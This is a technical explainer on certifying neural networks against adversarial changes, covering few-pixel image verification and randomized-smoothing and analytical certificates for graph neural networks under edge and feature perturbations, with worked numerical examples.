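At five pixels, the original CoVerD verified only 100 candidates. FocusBranch's successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. At six pixels, FocusBranch's success rate fell from 87% to 57%, and on one Fashion-MNIST network it verified only 4 of 47 candidates. The older tools would do better with more time, since CoVerD's own evaluation allowed five hours per image.

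Both ways of splitting help FocusBranch verify more candidates. On one fully connected network, it verified 61 of 70 candidates against five-pixel attacks with both, 49 when it could only add pixels to the focus set, and 56 when it could only use covering designs.

On convolutional networks, though, most of the improvement comes from processing many nodes at once on the graphics cards. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing, FocusBranch still led on fully connected networks, with 292 proofs against 197, but fell behind on convolutional ones, with 140 against 155. A unit in an early convolutional layer depends on only a few pixels, and an attacker who can freely place even one change can choose the most damaging of those pixels. Low levels therefore give poor bounds, and FocusBranch almost always starts at level r, as CoVerD does. Small differences in these single-card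 tests mean little, because repeating one of them changed FocusBranch's count from 15 to 18 and CoVerD's from 18 to 12.

Applying MILP directly to the whole problem worked surprisingly well on fully connected networks. Over all four budgets, it verified 1,245 candidates, compared with 1,235 for CoVerD with the improved bound and 1,599 for FocusBranch. But direct MILP failed on every convolutional network. The fully connected networks may be unusually easy to verify, because Deng and colleagues had trained five of the six specifically to resist few-pixel changes.

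### A proof about the unmodified network

A successful verification applies to the network that people use. It does not depend on a random sample, and the network still makes each prediction in a single run.

Verification can also determine an image's exact robustness radius. Deng and colleagues show images that FocusBranch proved safe against changes to r pixels, and the solver found an adversarial example for each with r + 1 changed pixels. Ablation, by contrast, left a wide gap on MNIST between the certified radius and the best attack.

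But verification only measures the robustness that a network already has, and ordinary networks often have little. Across the 11 networks in the table, 318 of the 1,058 correctly classified images had known five-pixel attacks, so no verifier can certify them against five-pixel changes. If one counts all 100 test images, as for ablation, seven of the nine MNIST networks have a median certified radius of five pixels, compared with up to 10 for ablation. Someone who needs a large certified radius is therefore better off with a classifier designed to have one. Verification is useful for checking a small network before using it.

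A proof of this kind also depends on correct software. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a library for computing linear bounds, reported some images as verified when other tools had found adversarial examples for them. The method is sound, but the code assumed that every input value lay between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used inputs on a different scale.

Network size is the main obstacle. Each additional layer loosens the bounds, so more nodes fail and the solver has more to do. The largest network Deng and colleagues tested has 34,688 units, and they tried it only with three changed pixels on ten MNIST images. FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates, taking 13 minutes on average.

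There is even less evidence for colour photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 units, Deng and colleagues again used ten images and three changed pixels. Only five of the images were candidates, and FocusBranch verified four of them with parallel processing and none without it.

They did not test ImageNet, where both the networks and the images are much larger. A picture with 50,176 pixels has about 2.1 × 10¹³ sets of three pixels, nearly nine times the number of five-pixel sets in an MNIST digit.

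## How can any graph neural network be certified against added and deleted edges?

Exact verification has to analyze a network's equations and has so far worked only on small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works for any GNN, and Zargarbashi and colleagues judge that it has scaled to larger models and reached higher certified accuracy. For a graph, it makes random copies by deleting some edges and adding others. It is difficult to find noise that hides the attacker's edges without also obscuring the real ones.

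### The worst classifier for a given noise

The method derives from the random replacement noise of Lee and colleagues, which keeps each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of its other possible values. An entry of an adjacency vector has only one other value, so replacing it adds or deletes an edge.

Under ablation, a copy that shows a changed pixel can come from only one of the two images. When the noise flips entries instead, it can add the same edge to a copy of the original graph that the attacker added to the altered one. Every copy is therefore possible for both graphs, and the proof has to compare how likely it is under each. The *likelihood ratio* of a copy is its probability under the original graph x divided by its probability under the altered graph x′. Lee and colleagues group copies with the same ratio into regions and then construct the worst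 base classifier that fits the observed votes. This classifier gives the leading label y to the region with the highest ratio first, then to the next, until it has used up y's vote share. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument from the top-k certificates, with more than three regions.

Suppose the noise flips each entry with probability 0.3, the attacker has changed two entries, and y has a vote share of 0.95. Only the two changed entries matter, because the noise has the same effect wherever x and x′ agree. A copy can differ from x in neither, one or both of those two entries.

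| Changed entries in which the copy differs from x | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Votes for y on x | Votes for y on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.218 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.728 |

The first two regions use up 0.91 of y's share. The remaining 0.04 must go into the last region, where it covers 0.04/0.09, or 44%, of the copies. The altered graph lands in that region with probability 0.49, so y gets another 0.218 there. No classifier with the same vote share on x can give y less than 0.728 on x′. The same calculation gives 0.883, 0.603, 0.532 and 0.427 for one, three, four and five changes, so the certified radius is four.

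On binary data, this noise also gives better guarantees than Gaussian noise. Adding Gaussian noise to a 0 or a 1 and rounding the result to the nearer of the two is equivalent to flipping the value at random. Lee and colleagues used both analyses to certify one MNIST network, with images reduced to black and white. The average certified radius was 3.46 pixels when they analysed the noise as flips and 1.80 when they analysed it as Gaussian. The Gaussian radius is smaller because that analysis must also hold for classifiers that use the exact noisy values, while this network receives only the rounded ones.

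The worst classifier is still an extreme case, since its label depends on whether the noise flipped a few particular entries. Lee and colleagues measured how much the certificates understate robustness as a result by trying every possible change to one or two pixels of the MNIST images. With one changed pixel, 92.1% of the images had a certificate and 95.4% were actually safe. With two, 77.4% had a certificate and 92.6% were safe.

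For a decision tree that uses each feature at most once, they could calculate the exact effect of the worst attack without searching. On a set of molecules with 1,024 yes-or-no features, the general bound differed from the exact value by 0.358 on average for one changed feature and by 0.402 for two. Both gaps are most of the 0.5 drop that turns a unanimous vote into a lost majority. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues make the same criticism of smoothing certificates for graphs, which ignore how a GNN passes messages.

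### The same noise on graphs

*Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) was an early application of randomized smoothing to graphs. Community detection divides a graph into groups of closely connected nodes. Wang and colleagues describe turning this into a yes-or-no classification of whether a given set of nodes belongs to the same community, and then smoothing the answer.

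Wang and colleagues extend the approach to GNNs with any number of labels. They flip each entry with the same probability and group the noisy graphs into regions by likelihood ratio. They then calculate a lower limit for the leading label and an upper limit for its strongest rival. For the rival, they fill the regions in the opposite order, starting with the graphs that the attack makes more likely. The certified radius is the largest number of changed edges for which the leading label's lower limit is above the rival's upper limit. They estimate the vote shares with SimuEM, the simultaneous bounds from the top-k work.

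They also prove that this radius is tight if a tie counts as a loss. For any larger change, the proof builds a base classifier that fails. It gives the leading label and its rival the regions from the worst-case calculation and divides the remaining graphs among the other labels. This works only if real votes could satisfy the bounds. With three labels, for example, a share of 0.6 for the leader and at most 0.1 for each of the others would leave 0.2 of the votes without a label. If the bounds are consistent, a larger certificate requires either different noise or some knowledge of the GNN.

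In their experiments on Cora, Wang and colleagues use a graph convolutional network as the base classifier. The attacker can change only the target paper's own edges, so the vector has 2,707 entries, one for each other paper. The noise keeps each entry with probability 0.7. With 50,000 noisy copies, certified accuracy on 100 test papers is 0.55 for five changed edges, 0.50 for ten and 0.49 for fifteen, so the last two results differ by one paper.

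The figure for fifteen edges depends on the larger sample. With the default of 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error divided among seven labels, even a unanimous vote only establishes a share of at least about 0.9991, which is enough to certify fourteen changed edges but not fifteen.

This certificate covers only changes to the target's own links, so it does not cover some attacks. In the toy network at the beginning, for example, a forged link between B and C changed the prediction for A. A certificate for the whole graph would cover such a link.

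The restriction also keeps the noise away from the rest of the graph, but the target's own links are still mostly noise. A Cora paper has four links on average. Flipping 30% of its 2,707 possible links removes about one real link and adds around 810 random ones, so false neighbours outnumber true ones by nearly 300 to 1. The GNN can learn hardly anything from these neighbours, which suggests that much of the certified accuracy comes from the node features, which are the words in the paper itself. At a keep probability of 0.5, every possible set of links is equally likely, whatever the real links are. Wang and colleagues find that certified accuracy then stays the same for any number of changed edges, because the smoothed classifier uses only the node features.

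The same caution applies to graph classification. On MUTAG, a smoothed GNN has a certified accuracy of 0.45 for five or ten changed edges and 0.40 for fifteen. MUTAG has only two labels, so a model that always predicted the more common one would be right about at least half of the molecules, regardless of the attack. The test set has only about 19 molecules, so each one changes the accuracy by about five percentage points.

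### One per cent is too much noise

Certifying against changes anywhere in the graph requires noise on every pair of nodes, and almost every pair in a real graph is unconnected. Bojchevski and colleagues use Cora-ML, another citation graph, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. If the noise flips 1% of the entries in the full adjacency matrix, it changes about 79,000 of them. Each undirected link appears twice in the matrix, so the noise adds about 39,500 false links. Each link joins two papers, so a paper gains about 28 false links on average. It has only about six real ones, so even 1% noise makes false links far outnumber real ones.

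Noise that flips each entry with a probability of only 1% also provides hardly any protection, because a noisy copy usually shows whether the attacker changed a given entry. Filling the regions as before, a guarantee requires a vote share above 99.5% for one changed edge and above 99.995% for two. With 30% noise, the thresholds fall to 79% and 90%, but the noise would add more than a million links to Cora-ML.

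### Separate noise for edges and non-edges

Bojchevski and colleagues solve this by deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing one with a much smaller probability p₊. With p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.00002, a copy of Cora-ML loses about 3,200 of its edges and gains about 79 false ones. They call this noise *sparsity-aware* because it accounts for how few entries in the adjacency matrix are 1.

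The proof must treat additions and deletions separately because the noise affects them differently. Suppose the attacker adds r_a edges and deletes r_d. In a noisy copy of the original graph x, each of the r_a node pairs that the attacker connects becomes an edge with probability p₊, and each of the r_d edges that the attacker deletes disappears with probability p₋. In a noisy copy of the altered graph x′, each added edge remains with probability 1 − p₋, and each deleted edge stays absent with probability 1 − p₊.

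One might expect to need a region for every combination of changed additions and changed deletions. But the likelihood ratio depends only on q, the total number of attacked pairs in which the copy differs from x. For either kind of pair, one more difference multiplies the ratio by

p₊p₋ / ((1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)).

There are therefore only r_a + r_d + 1 regions, one for each q = 0, 1, …, r_a + r_d. In practice p₊ + p₋ is below 1, so the factor is also below 1 and the regions are already in the right order.

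The probability of each region comes from the *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success. For copies of x, there are r_a trials with probability p₊ and r_d with probability p₋. For copies of x′, the probabilities are 1 − p₋ and 1 − p₊. With p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 and one change of each kind, the regions are:

| q | Probability from x | Probability from x′ |
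|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 |

If y has a vote share of 0.99, the worst classifier puts 0.396 of it in the first region and 0.594 in the second. After the attack, y's share is 0.006 + 0.594 = 0.600, which is still a majority.

The size of the graph does not appear in this calculation. Lee and colleagues had divided the copies into as many as (d + 1)² regions, which for the 3.9 million possible links in Cora-ML would be more than 10¹³. Their calculation for images of ImageNet size took about four days for each noise level and radius. Bojchevski and colleagues need 2.5 milliseconds and get the same certified accuracy, from 54% for one changed colour channel to 18% for seven. (Neither time includes running the network.)

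The same approach can cover changes to edges and node features together, with separate noise for each. If the budget is two additions and five deletions for both edges and features, they have eight regions each, so the calculation has to go through 64 combinations.

### Noise that only deletes edges

If p₊ is zero, the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability 0.6, and the leading label y again has a vote share of 0.99. The protection this gives depends heavily on whether the attacker adds or deletes edges.

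If the attacker adds r edges, a copy of the altered graph looks like a copy of the original only when the noise deletes all r of them. This happens with probability 0.6^r. On those copies y keeps its share of 0.99. The remaining copies contain at least one forged edge and can never come from the original graph, so the votes on the original reveal nothing about them. In the worst case y loses them all, which leaves

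0.99 × 0.6^r.

If the attacker deletes r edges instead, every copy of the altered graph lacks all r of them. The original graph also produces such copies, again with probability 0.6^r. On the original graph, 1% of the votes went to other labels, and in the worst case all of these votes were on copies without the r edges. Their share among such copies is then 0.01/0.6^r, and y keeps at least

1 − 0.01/0.6^r

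as long as this is not negative.

| Changed edges (r) | Lowest share of y if the attacker adds r edges | Lowest share of y if the attacker deletes r edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.643 |
| 8 | 0.017 | 0.405 |

With the same votes and the same noise, the certified radius is seven for deletions but only one for additions, because adding edges produces graphs that the noise could never have generated from the original. The smoothed classifier has already voted on the graphs produced by deleting edges, so the certificate only has to bound how many of those votes could be for other labels.

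A higher vote share for y therefore increases only the radius for deletions. If the share rises to 0.999, that radius goes from seven to twelve. The radius for additions stays at one even if the vote is unanimous, because 0.6² is 0.36, which is below one half. Increasing it requires a higher deletion probability p₋. The limit is three added edges with p₋ = 0.8 and six with p₋ = 0.9, but at 0.9 only a tenth of the edges remain on average.

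Adding a few random edges would remove this limit. With p₊ = 0.01 and the original vote share of 0.99, the radius for additions rises from one to three, while the radius for deletions stays at seven. In Cora-ML, though, p₊ = 0.01 again adds 39,500 false links. The graph remains recognisable with p₊ = 0.00002 and p₋ = 0.4, which Bojchevski and colleagues use in one experiment, but the majority is then guaranteed to hold after one added edge only if the original vote share was above 99.998%.

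### Which graph is the starting point?

The weak guarantee for additions matters less in practice because the defender certifies the received graph. If an attacker has already added edges, the stronger certificate, for deletions, covers that attack. With the votes above, up to seven forged edges anywhere in the received graph could not have changed the prediction. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that adding edges is easier than removing them in many applications, so the deletion certificate is the more useful one. On a social network, for example, someone can follow strangers but cannot make other people unfollow each other.

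The defender may still not get a certificate. An attacker who adds seven edges may lower the vote share on the received graph below 0.99, which would make the certified radius smaller than seven. The attack can therefore prevent certification, but it cannot get a changed prediction certified, except for the small chance of an unlucky sample. Experiments usually certify clean test graphs, so their figures for deletions show how often a certificate is available before any attack.

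### What separate noise achieved

Bojchevski and colleagues published a table of average radii for changes to the words in Cora-ML papers rather than the links between them. Each paper has a vector recording which of 2,879 possible words it contains. About 51 are present, so these vectors are sparse too. The attacker may add or delete words in any paper. The base classifier is a graph convolutional network.

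| Noise | Average radius for deleted words | Average radius for added words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flips, 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, 20% of entries kept | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

For the two methods that ignore sparsity, Bojchevski and colleagues chose the strongest noise that kept accuracy reasonable. Using separate probabilities for additions and deletions raises the average radius for deletions five- to ninefold. Without random additions (last row), the radius for deletions is the largest in the table, while the radius for additions averages 2.14 and cannot exceed three, the same asymmetry as in the calculation for edges.

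Noise on the words harms accuracy far less than noise on the links. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, each paper gains about 28 random words and loses about 30 of its own. Yet accuracy without an attack varied by at most 2% across the levels of word noise that Bojchevski and colleagues compared, and moderate noise improved it. They liken this to dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. With noise on the links, accuracy fell as the noise increased. The radii in the table therefore cannot serve as estimates for links, although Bojchevski and colleagues say that sparsity-aware noise has an even larger advantage on links.

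They also compared three GNNs under changes to the links. Additions were the hardest to certify, and they concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially to structural changes. They explain this by noting that most papers have few links, so an attacker can easily outweigh them with a few false ones. That is true of the models, and it agrees with the attacks in which a single edge was often enough. But the certificate is also weaker for additions, as the calculation with identical votes shows. A low certified radius for added edges is therefore partly due to the noise, and the two causes can't be separated using these figures.

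The ranking of the models depended on the attack. APPNP, which spreads each node's own prediction across the graph, was the most robust to changed links. When the attacker changed words instead, the graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, did best. The three models can be compared because the certificate works for every GNN, so the same noise and the same proof apply to each.

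Sampling takes most of the computing time. Bojchevski and colleagues use a million noisy copies of the graph, but one run of a GNN labels every node, so the same copies can be used to certify all the test nodes. Certifying every test node on Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. As with ablation, they also train the GNN on noisy copies, which consistently increased the share of nodes they could certify.

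They also certified MUTAG, with p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.4, and report that a high proportion of the molecules withstood added and deleted edges. A molecule with 18 atoms has about 150 pairs of atoms, so this noise adds about 26 random bonds, more than a molecule of that size usually has. It is unclear what a classifier recognises in such a noisy copy beyond the kinds of atoms and perhaps their number.

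### Treating some edges differently

One way to improve the certificate is to vary the noise across the graph, since the noise determines which changes the certificate can cover. Osselin (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, argues that equal noise on all pairs of nodes is too restrictive when some pairs matter more to the prediction than others. A single radius has to hold for the most damaging pairs, so it understates how many harmless changes the model could withstand. The proposed method uses different amounts of noise for different parts of the graph, so the certified number of changes can also differ between parts.

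The resulting guarantee is more detailed but harder to summarise. For instance, it might cover two changes within a molecule's ring and eight outside it, which is neither simply better nor simply worse than covering four changes anywhere. The division also has to reflect what an attacker can do, because adding more noise to pairs that no attacker can change would increase a radius without increasing protection.

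### Repairing the noisy graphs

Another approach keeps the noise but reduces its effect on the GNN. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds two steps to smoothing. Before the GNN processes a noisy graph, an *augmentation* step is meant to clean it up. After the GNN makes a prediction, a filter determines whether it counts as a vote, for example by leaving out predictions with low confidence.

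The first step needs no new proof because the certificate holds for any base classifier, and the cleaning step and the GNN together form one. If the cleaning works, votes become more consistent and the certified radius grows with the same noise. A bad cleaning step would lower the vote shares, but the certificate would still be valid.

The paper's best-known result is a 409% increase in certified accuracy on Cora-ML when the attacker can add 20 edges. The baseline is 14%, about what one would expect from guessing among seven equally common topics, so the increase brings certified accuracy to about 71%. That would be high for 20 added edges, but the percentage increase is so large mostly because ordinary smoothing does so badly at this noise level. With noise that only deletes edges, certifying 20 additions requires p₋ to be at least 0.966, which would leave about 270 of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges.

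The filter is a more serious problem because it changes the vote. The winning label is now the one with the largest share among the counted copies, and the attacker can influence which copies are counted. The proof by Lai and colleagues combines vote shares among the counted copies with region probabilities for all copies. This step is not valid for every filter, as a small example shows.

Take noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.6, and consider one particular edge. It survives in 40% of the copies. Suppose the GNN gives all of these the label A, and the filter counts them all. The other 60% get the label B, but the filter counts only one in a hundred of them, or 0.6% of all copies. A then has 0.400/0.406 of the counted votes, or 98.5%. The deletion formula from above would put A's share after one deleted edge at no less than

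1 − 0.015/0.6 = 0.975.

But once the attacker deletes that edge, no copy contains it and every counted vote is for B, so a single deletion reverses a prediction that seemed safe by a wide margin.

A certificate has to rule out behavior this bad, even though a filter based on confidence may never show it on real data. Vote shares among the counted copies are not enough to rule it out, so Lai and colleagues' results that use the filter lack a valid guarantee unless another property of the filter supplies one. Their results with augmentation alone do not depend on this theorem.

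Votes can be filtered without losing the guarantee if "not counted" is treated as an extra label that can never win. All the vote shares then refer to the full set of copies, and the ordinary bounds for the leading label and its rivals apply. In the example, A has a share of 0.4 and B has 0.006. The surviving edge accounts for all of A's votes, so the bound allows A's share to fall to zero after one deletion, and the method correctly does not certify the prediction. This filter can still help when it removes votes from a strong rival, but it can no longer increase the leading label's share by shrinking the total.

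### Smoothing after poisoning

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses smoothing to compare models that an attacker has already damaged. It examines GNNs that use a large language model, for example to turn the text at each node into features. The experiment first poisons the graph heavily with Mettack, an attack that changes edges before training, and then estimates certified bounds from 10,000 noisy copies at 95% confidence.

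These bounds cover only further changes to the links, not the poisoning that has already happened. A model that has thoroughly learned a wrong label can predict it very consistently and so have a large certified radius, which is why the radius is informative only together with the accuracy after poisoning. Certifying against the poisoning itself would require training a new GNN on each random copy to produce its vote, so 10,000 copies would mean training 10,000 networks.

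## What does analysing a specific graph network's equations give?

A smoothing certificate has to hold for the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. Anyone who has a network's trained weights can instead calculate how far that network's scores could move. This needs no random sampling, and the result applies to the network without added noise. But each method works only for certain architectures and changes, and changes to edges are much harder to analyse than changes to node features.

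### Changed words

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, certified predictions against changes to node features. On a citation graph, their attacker can add or delete up to q words in each paper and Q in total, but cannot change the links. The networks pass messages twice, so the calculation needs only the papers within two links of the target.

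As in image verification, the aim is to show that the predicted label's margin over every rival stays above zero. Zügner and Günnemann first calculate the range that each hidden unit's input can take. Suppose single word changes in one paper could raise the input by 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, and changes in a neighbouring paper could raise it by 0.6 or 0.2. If the attacker can make at most two changes in each paper (q = 2) and three in total (Q = 3), the largest possible rise is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3. The 0.7 is left out because it would be a third change in the same paper. Zügner and Günnemann then replace each ReLU whose input range includes zero with straight-line bounds above and below it, as is done for images.

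They also allow words to be partly present, with any value between 0 and 1, which turns the search for the worst attack into a linear program. This does not weaken the bound, because they prove that the program always has an optimal solution in which each word is either fully present or absent.

Solving a linear program for every paper and every rival label would be slow. Zügner and Günnemann therefore use its *dual*, a related maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. This lets them plug in standard values instead of searching for the best ones, so certifying a paper takes about as much computation as running the network once per label. On Cora-ML, this shortcut lowered the average certified Q by only 0.54 words.

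The dual solution also shows which words would most harm the prediction if changed. Running the real network with those words changed either produces an adversarial example or leaves the case undecided. Across three citation graphs, at most 30% of the papers were undecided at any value of Q.

Because the bound is quick to compute and differentiable, it can also be used in training. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty whenever the guaranteed margin of a labeled paper is below 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 90% for the right label against a single rival. For unlabeled papers, they use the network's current prediction as the label and lower the target to 0.41, or 60%, because that prediction may be wrong. The penalty is zero once a paper reaches its target, so it doesn't push the network to become even more certain.

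The table shows the results with Q = 12 in training and q set to 1% of the vocabulary.

| Graph | Training | Papers certified at Q = 12 | Average largest certified Q | Accuracy on unlabeled papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Standard | 17% | 6.77 | 67% |
| Citeseer | Robust | 76% | 18.48 | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Standard | 54% | 16.36 | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust | 91% | 35.58 | 83% |
| PubMed | Standard | 15% | 5.82 | 86% |
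| PubMed | Robust | 63% | 47.56 | 86% |

Robust training greatly increases the share of papers with certificates without reducing accuracy on unlabeled papers. However, a certificate applies to the predicted label, which may be wrong. On Citeseer, the robust network classifies about 71% of all papers correctly but has certificates for 76%, so some certified predictions must be wrong.

These radii are much larger than those from smoothing. When Bojchevski and colleagues flipped words at random with equal probability, the average certified radius on Cora-ML was 2.03 words, compared with 16.36 here for a network with standard training. Graph preparation and training differed between the two experiments, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, the difference suggests how much certified radius is lost because smoothing doesn't use the network's weights.

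Papers surrounded by others with the same predicted label are the most robust. For almost all Cora-ML papers certified against 50 or more changed words, at least 80% of the papers within two links have the same predicted label.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) analyses the same kind of network with a different method, abstract interpretation, which passes sets of possible values through the layers instead of single values. The paper also derives a guarantee for all the nodes of a graph together.

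### A network that is linear in PageRank

Changing a word leaves the averaging between neighbours as it was. Changing a link alters the averaging itself, at every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, keep the problem manageable by choosing a network in which the graph plays a simple role. A small neural network first scores each node from its own features alone, and the scores then spread along the links. For a given pair of labels, let h_v be the margin from node v's own features and m_v the margin after spreading. Then

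m_v = (1 − α) h_v + α × (average of m_u over the nodes u that v links to),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the neighbours count.

The same margin is an average of every node's h, weighted by v's *personalised PageRank*. A node's weight is the share of time a walker spends there if they start at v, follow a random link with probability α at each step and otherwise jump back to v. The margin is therefore linear in PageRank, as the certificate requires. Label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along links without a neural network, also has this property.

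Suppose first that the attacker has a budget for each node, counting the links that start there, but no limit on the total. To lower the margins, each node should link to nodes with low margins and drop links to nodes with high ones. Those margins depend on the other nodes' links, so Bojchevski and Günnemann use *policy iteration*, a standard method for sequential decision problems:

1. Calculate all the margins for the current graph.
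2. At each node, choose the permitted changes to its original links that look most damaging given these margins.
3. Repeat with the new graph until the choices stop changing.

An example graph has four nodes, with α = 0.5 and own margins h of 2 for A, 2 for B, −4 for C and −2 for D. The links are A→B, B→A, C→A and D→C. The attacker can add one link at each node but can't delete any.

| | Original graph | After round 1 | After round 2 |
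|---|---|---|---|
| Added links | none | A→D, B→D, C→D | A→C, B→C, C→D |
| Margin of A | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Margin of B | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Margin of C | −1.00 | −2.40 | −2.42 |
| Margin of D | −1.50 | −2.20 | −2.21 |

At the start D has the lowest margin, so the other three nodes link to it. This lowers C's margin below D's, and in the next round A and B link to C instead. D adds no link, because any new one would raise its average. A third round changes nothing, so this is the worst graph. The margins of A and B are still positive, which proves that both keep their label in all 81 graphs that the attacker could produce. The method calculated the margins for only three of them.

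For each ordered pair of labels, the same graph is the worst one for every node, so one run per pair certifies all the nodes. Seven topics need 42 runs. The answer is also exact, because a negative margin comes with the graph that produces it.

### Why a total budget makes it hard

This method fails when the total number of changes is limited, because the changes at each node can no longer be chosen independently. If the attacker in the example can add only one link in total, the most damaging choice for A is A→D, which lowers its margin to 0.92. With two links, the most damaging choice is A→D and B→D (0.73). With three, it is A→C, B→C and C→D (0.53), which includes neither of the previous two. An attacker who adds the most damaging link one at a time would therefore miss the worst three-link graph.

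Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the general problem is at least as hard as choosing the k new links that would most raise a web page's PageRank. Theorists expect that no efficient algorithm can solve that problem exactly or even get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

They therefore compute only a lower bound on the margin, using a linear program. Each changed link should count as one unit of the total budget, but the program counts it as the traffic that the random walk sends through the link's starting node, divided by the most traffic that node could receive. This ratio is never above one, so the attacker may get more changes than the budget allows. The bound is valid but can be loose, so a node with a negative bound may still be robust. The program also has to run separately for each target.

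In the experiments, the per-node budget grows with the number of links. At attack strength s, the attacker can change up to d − 11 + s links at a node with d links, or none if that number is negative. At s = 10, the budget allows removing all but one of a node's links, or adding the same number, at every node at once. A certificate for such an attack may cover thousands of changes, so it is not comparable with a radius of a few edges anywhere in the graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann also protect a minimal set of links from the attacker to keep the graph connected.

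Far more nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete links than when it could also add them. Because this certificate is exact, the gap reflects the network's own weakness. With smoothing, the noise could also have caused it. Lowering α made many more nodes robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training with the worst-case margin increased the share of certified nodes by about 13% at the attack strength used in training, and slightly improved ordinary predictions on Citeseer. Policy iteration took a few seconds with 10,000 links open to change.

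### Deleted edges in a graph convolutional network

A graph convolutional network depends on the graph in a more complicated way. *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) certifies the received graph against edge deletions, up to q at each node and Q in total, so it covers an attacker who has inserted edges within those limits.

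The network multiplies each message between nodes i and j by

1 / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)),

where d_i and d_j are their numbers of links. If both nodes have three links, the weight is 0.25. If i loses one of its other links, the weight rises to 0.289. A single deletion thus changes the weights of all the remaining links at both of its ends.

Zügner and Günnemann therefore search over the weights instead of the links. If each node can lose one link, the weight in the example is at most 1/√(3 × 3) = 0.333, and it is zero if the attack removes that link. They derive similar limits for all the weights at a node and for the whole graph. The resulting set contains every matrix of weights that the attacker can produce, along with many that don't correspond to any graph.

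The second layer is also hard to bound because the unknown weights multiply hidden values that depend on the same weights, and ordinary linear bounds on such products are loose. Zügner and Günnemann use *branch and bound*, which divides the possible values into smaller and smaller ranges and bounds the margin in each one with a linear program. The node is certified if the lower bound rises above zero, but if the upper bound falls below zero, the search stops without a decision, because the matrix that makes the margin negative may not correspond to any real graph.

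On Cora-ML, about 80% of the searches ended within 50 steps. Zügner and Günnemann report that the method certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. They also found that a single changed edge could alter the predicted label of up to 11% of the nodes.

Training on attacked graphs did not improve these figures. Only the same researchers' 2019 method of training against changed words consistently helped, even though it never changes a link.

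*Certified Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presented a certificate for graph classification. Wang and colleagues describe its main tools as dualization and convex envelopes. A convex envelope is the highest convex function that never exceeds the original, so its minimum is easier to find and still gives a valid lower bound. Like the other analytical certificates for graph convolutional networks, the proof does not apply to other types of GNN.

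### Exact verification

Exact verifiers handle more architectures by searching until they find an attack or a proof of robustness. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) used mixed-integer programming, which also decides the hardest cases for images. Its verifier, SCIP-MPNN, handles networks that sum the values of each node's neighbours. GNNev, the verifier from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, also handles networks that take the maximum or the mean.

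GNNev first calculates how far each node's values can move within the attacker's budget. Suppose a node has one neighbour that the attacker can't remove, with a value between 0 and 1, and two removable neighbours, with values between 2 and 3 and between 3 and 5. The attacker could also link it to two other nodes, with values from −3 to 4 and from −2 to 2. With a budget of one change, the mean of the neighbours' values lies between 0.5 and 3.25. If the budget were ignored, the range would be −1.67 to 3.33.

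The solver then works backwards from the last layer, starting with only these ranges for the values that enter it. If no combination of those values overturns the prediction, the network is robust. If one does, the earlier layers may be unable to produce it, so GNNev adds the previous layer and checks again. GNNev therefore verifies many robust cases without using the full network.

On Cora, with three-layer networks that add up the values of each node's neighbours, GNNev decided all 2,708 nodes within the 300-second limit for each. It took 5.1 seconds on average for one deletion and 8.1 seconds for up to ten, while SCIP-MPNN took about 14 seconds. Both tools checked only one rival label, so these results do not cover a change to any other label.

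The number of nodes in a graph is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. The protein graphs in ENZYMES average only 33 nodes, yet GNNev decided just 495 of the 600 graphs for two deletions and 152 for five. In graph classification every node counts towards the label, whereas on Cora the solver needs only the nodes near the target. The largest graph tested, a network of Yelp reviews, has 45,954 nodes, but the sample of 1,000 included only nodes with between 2 and 200 others within three steps.

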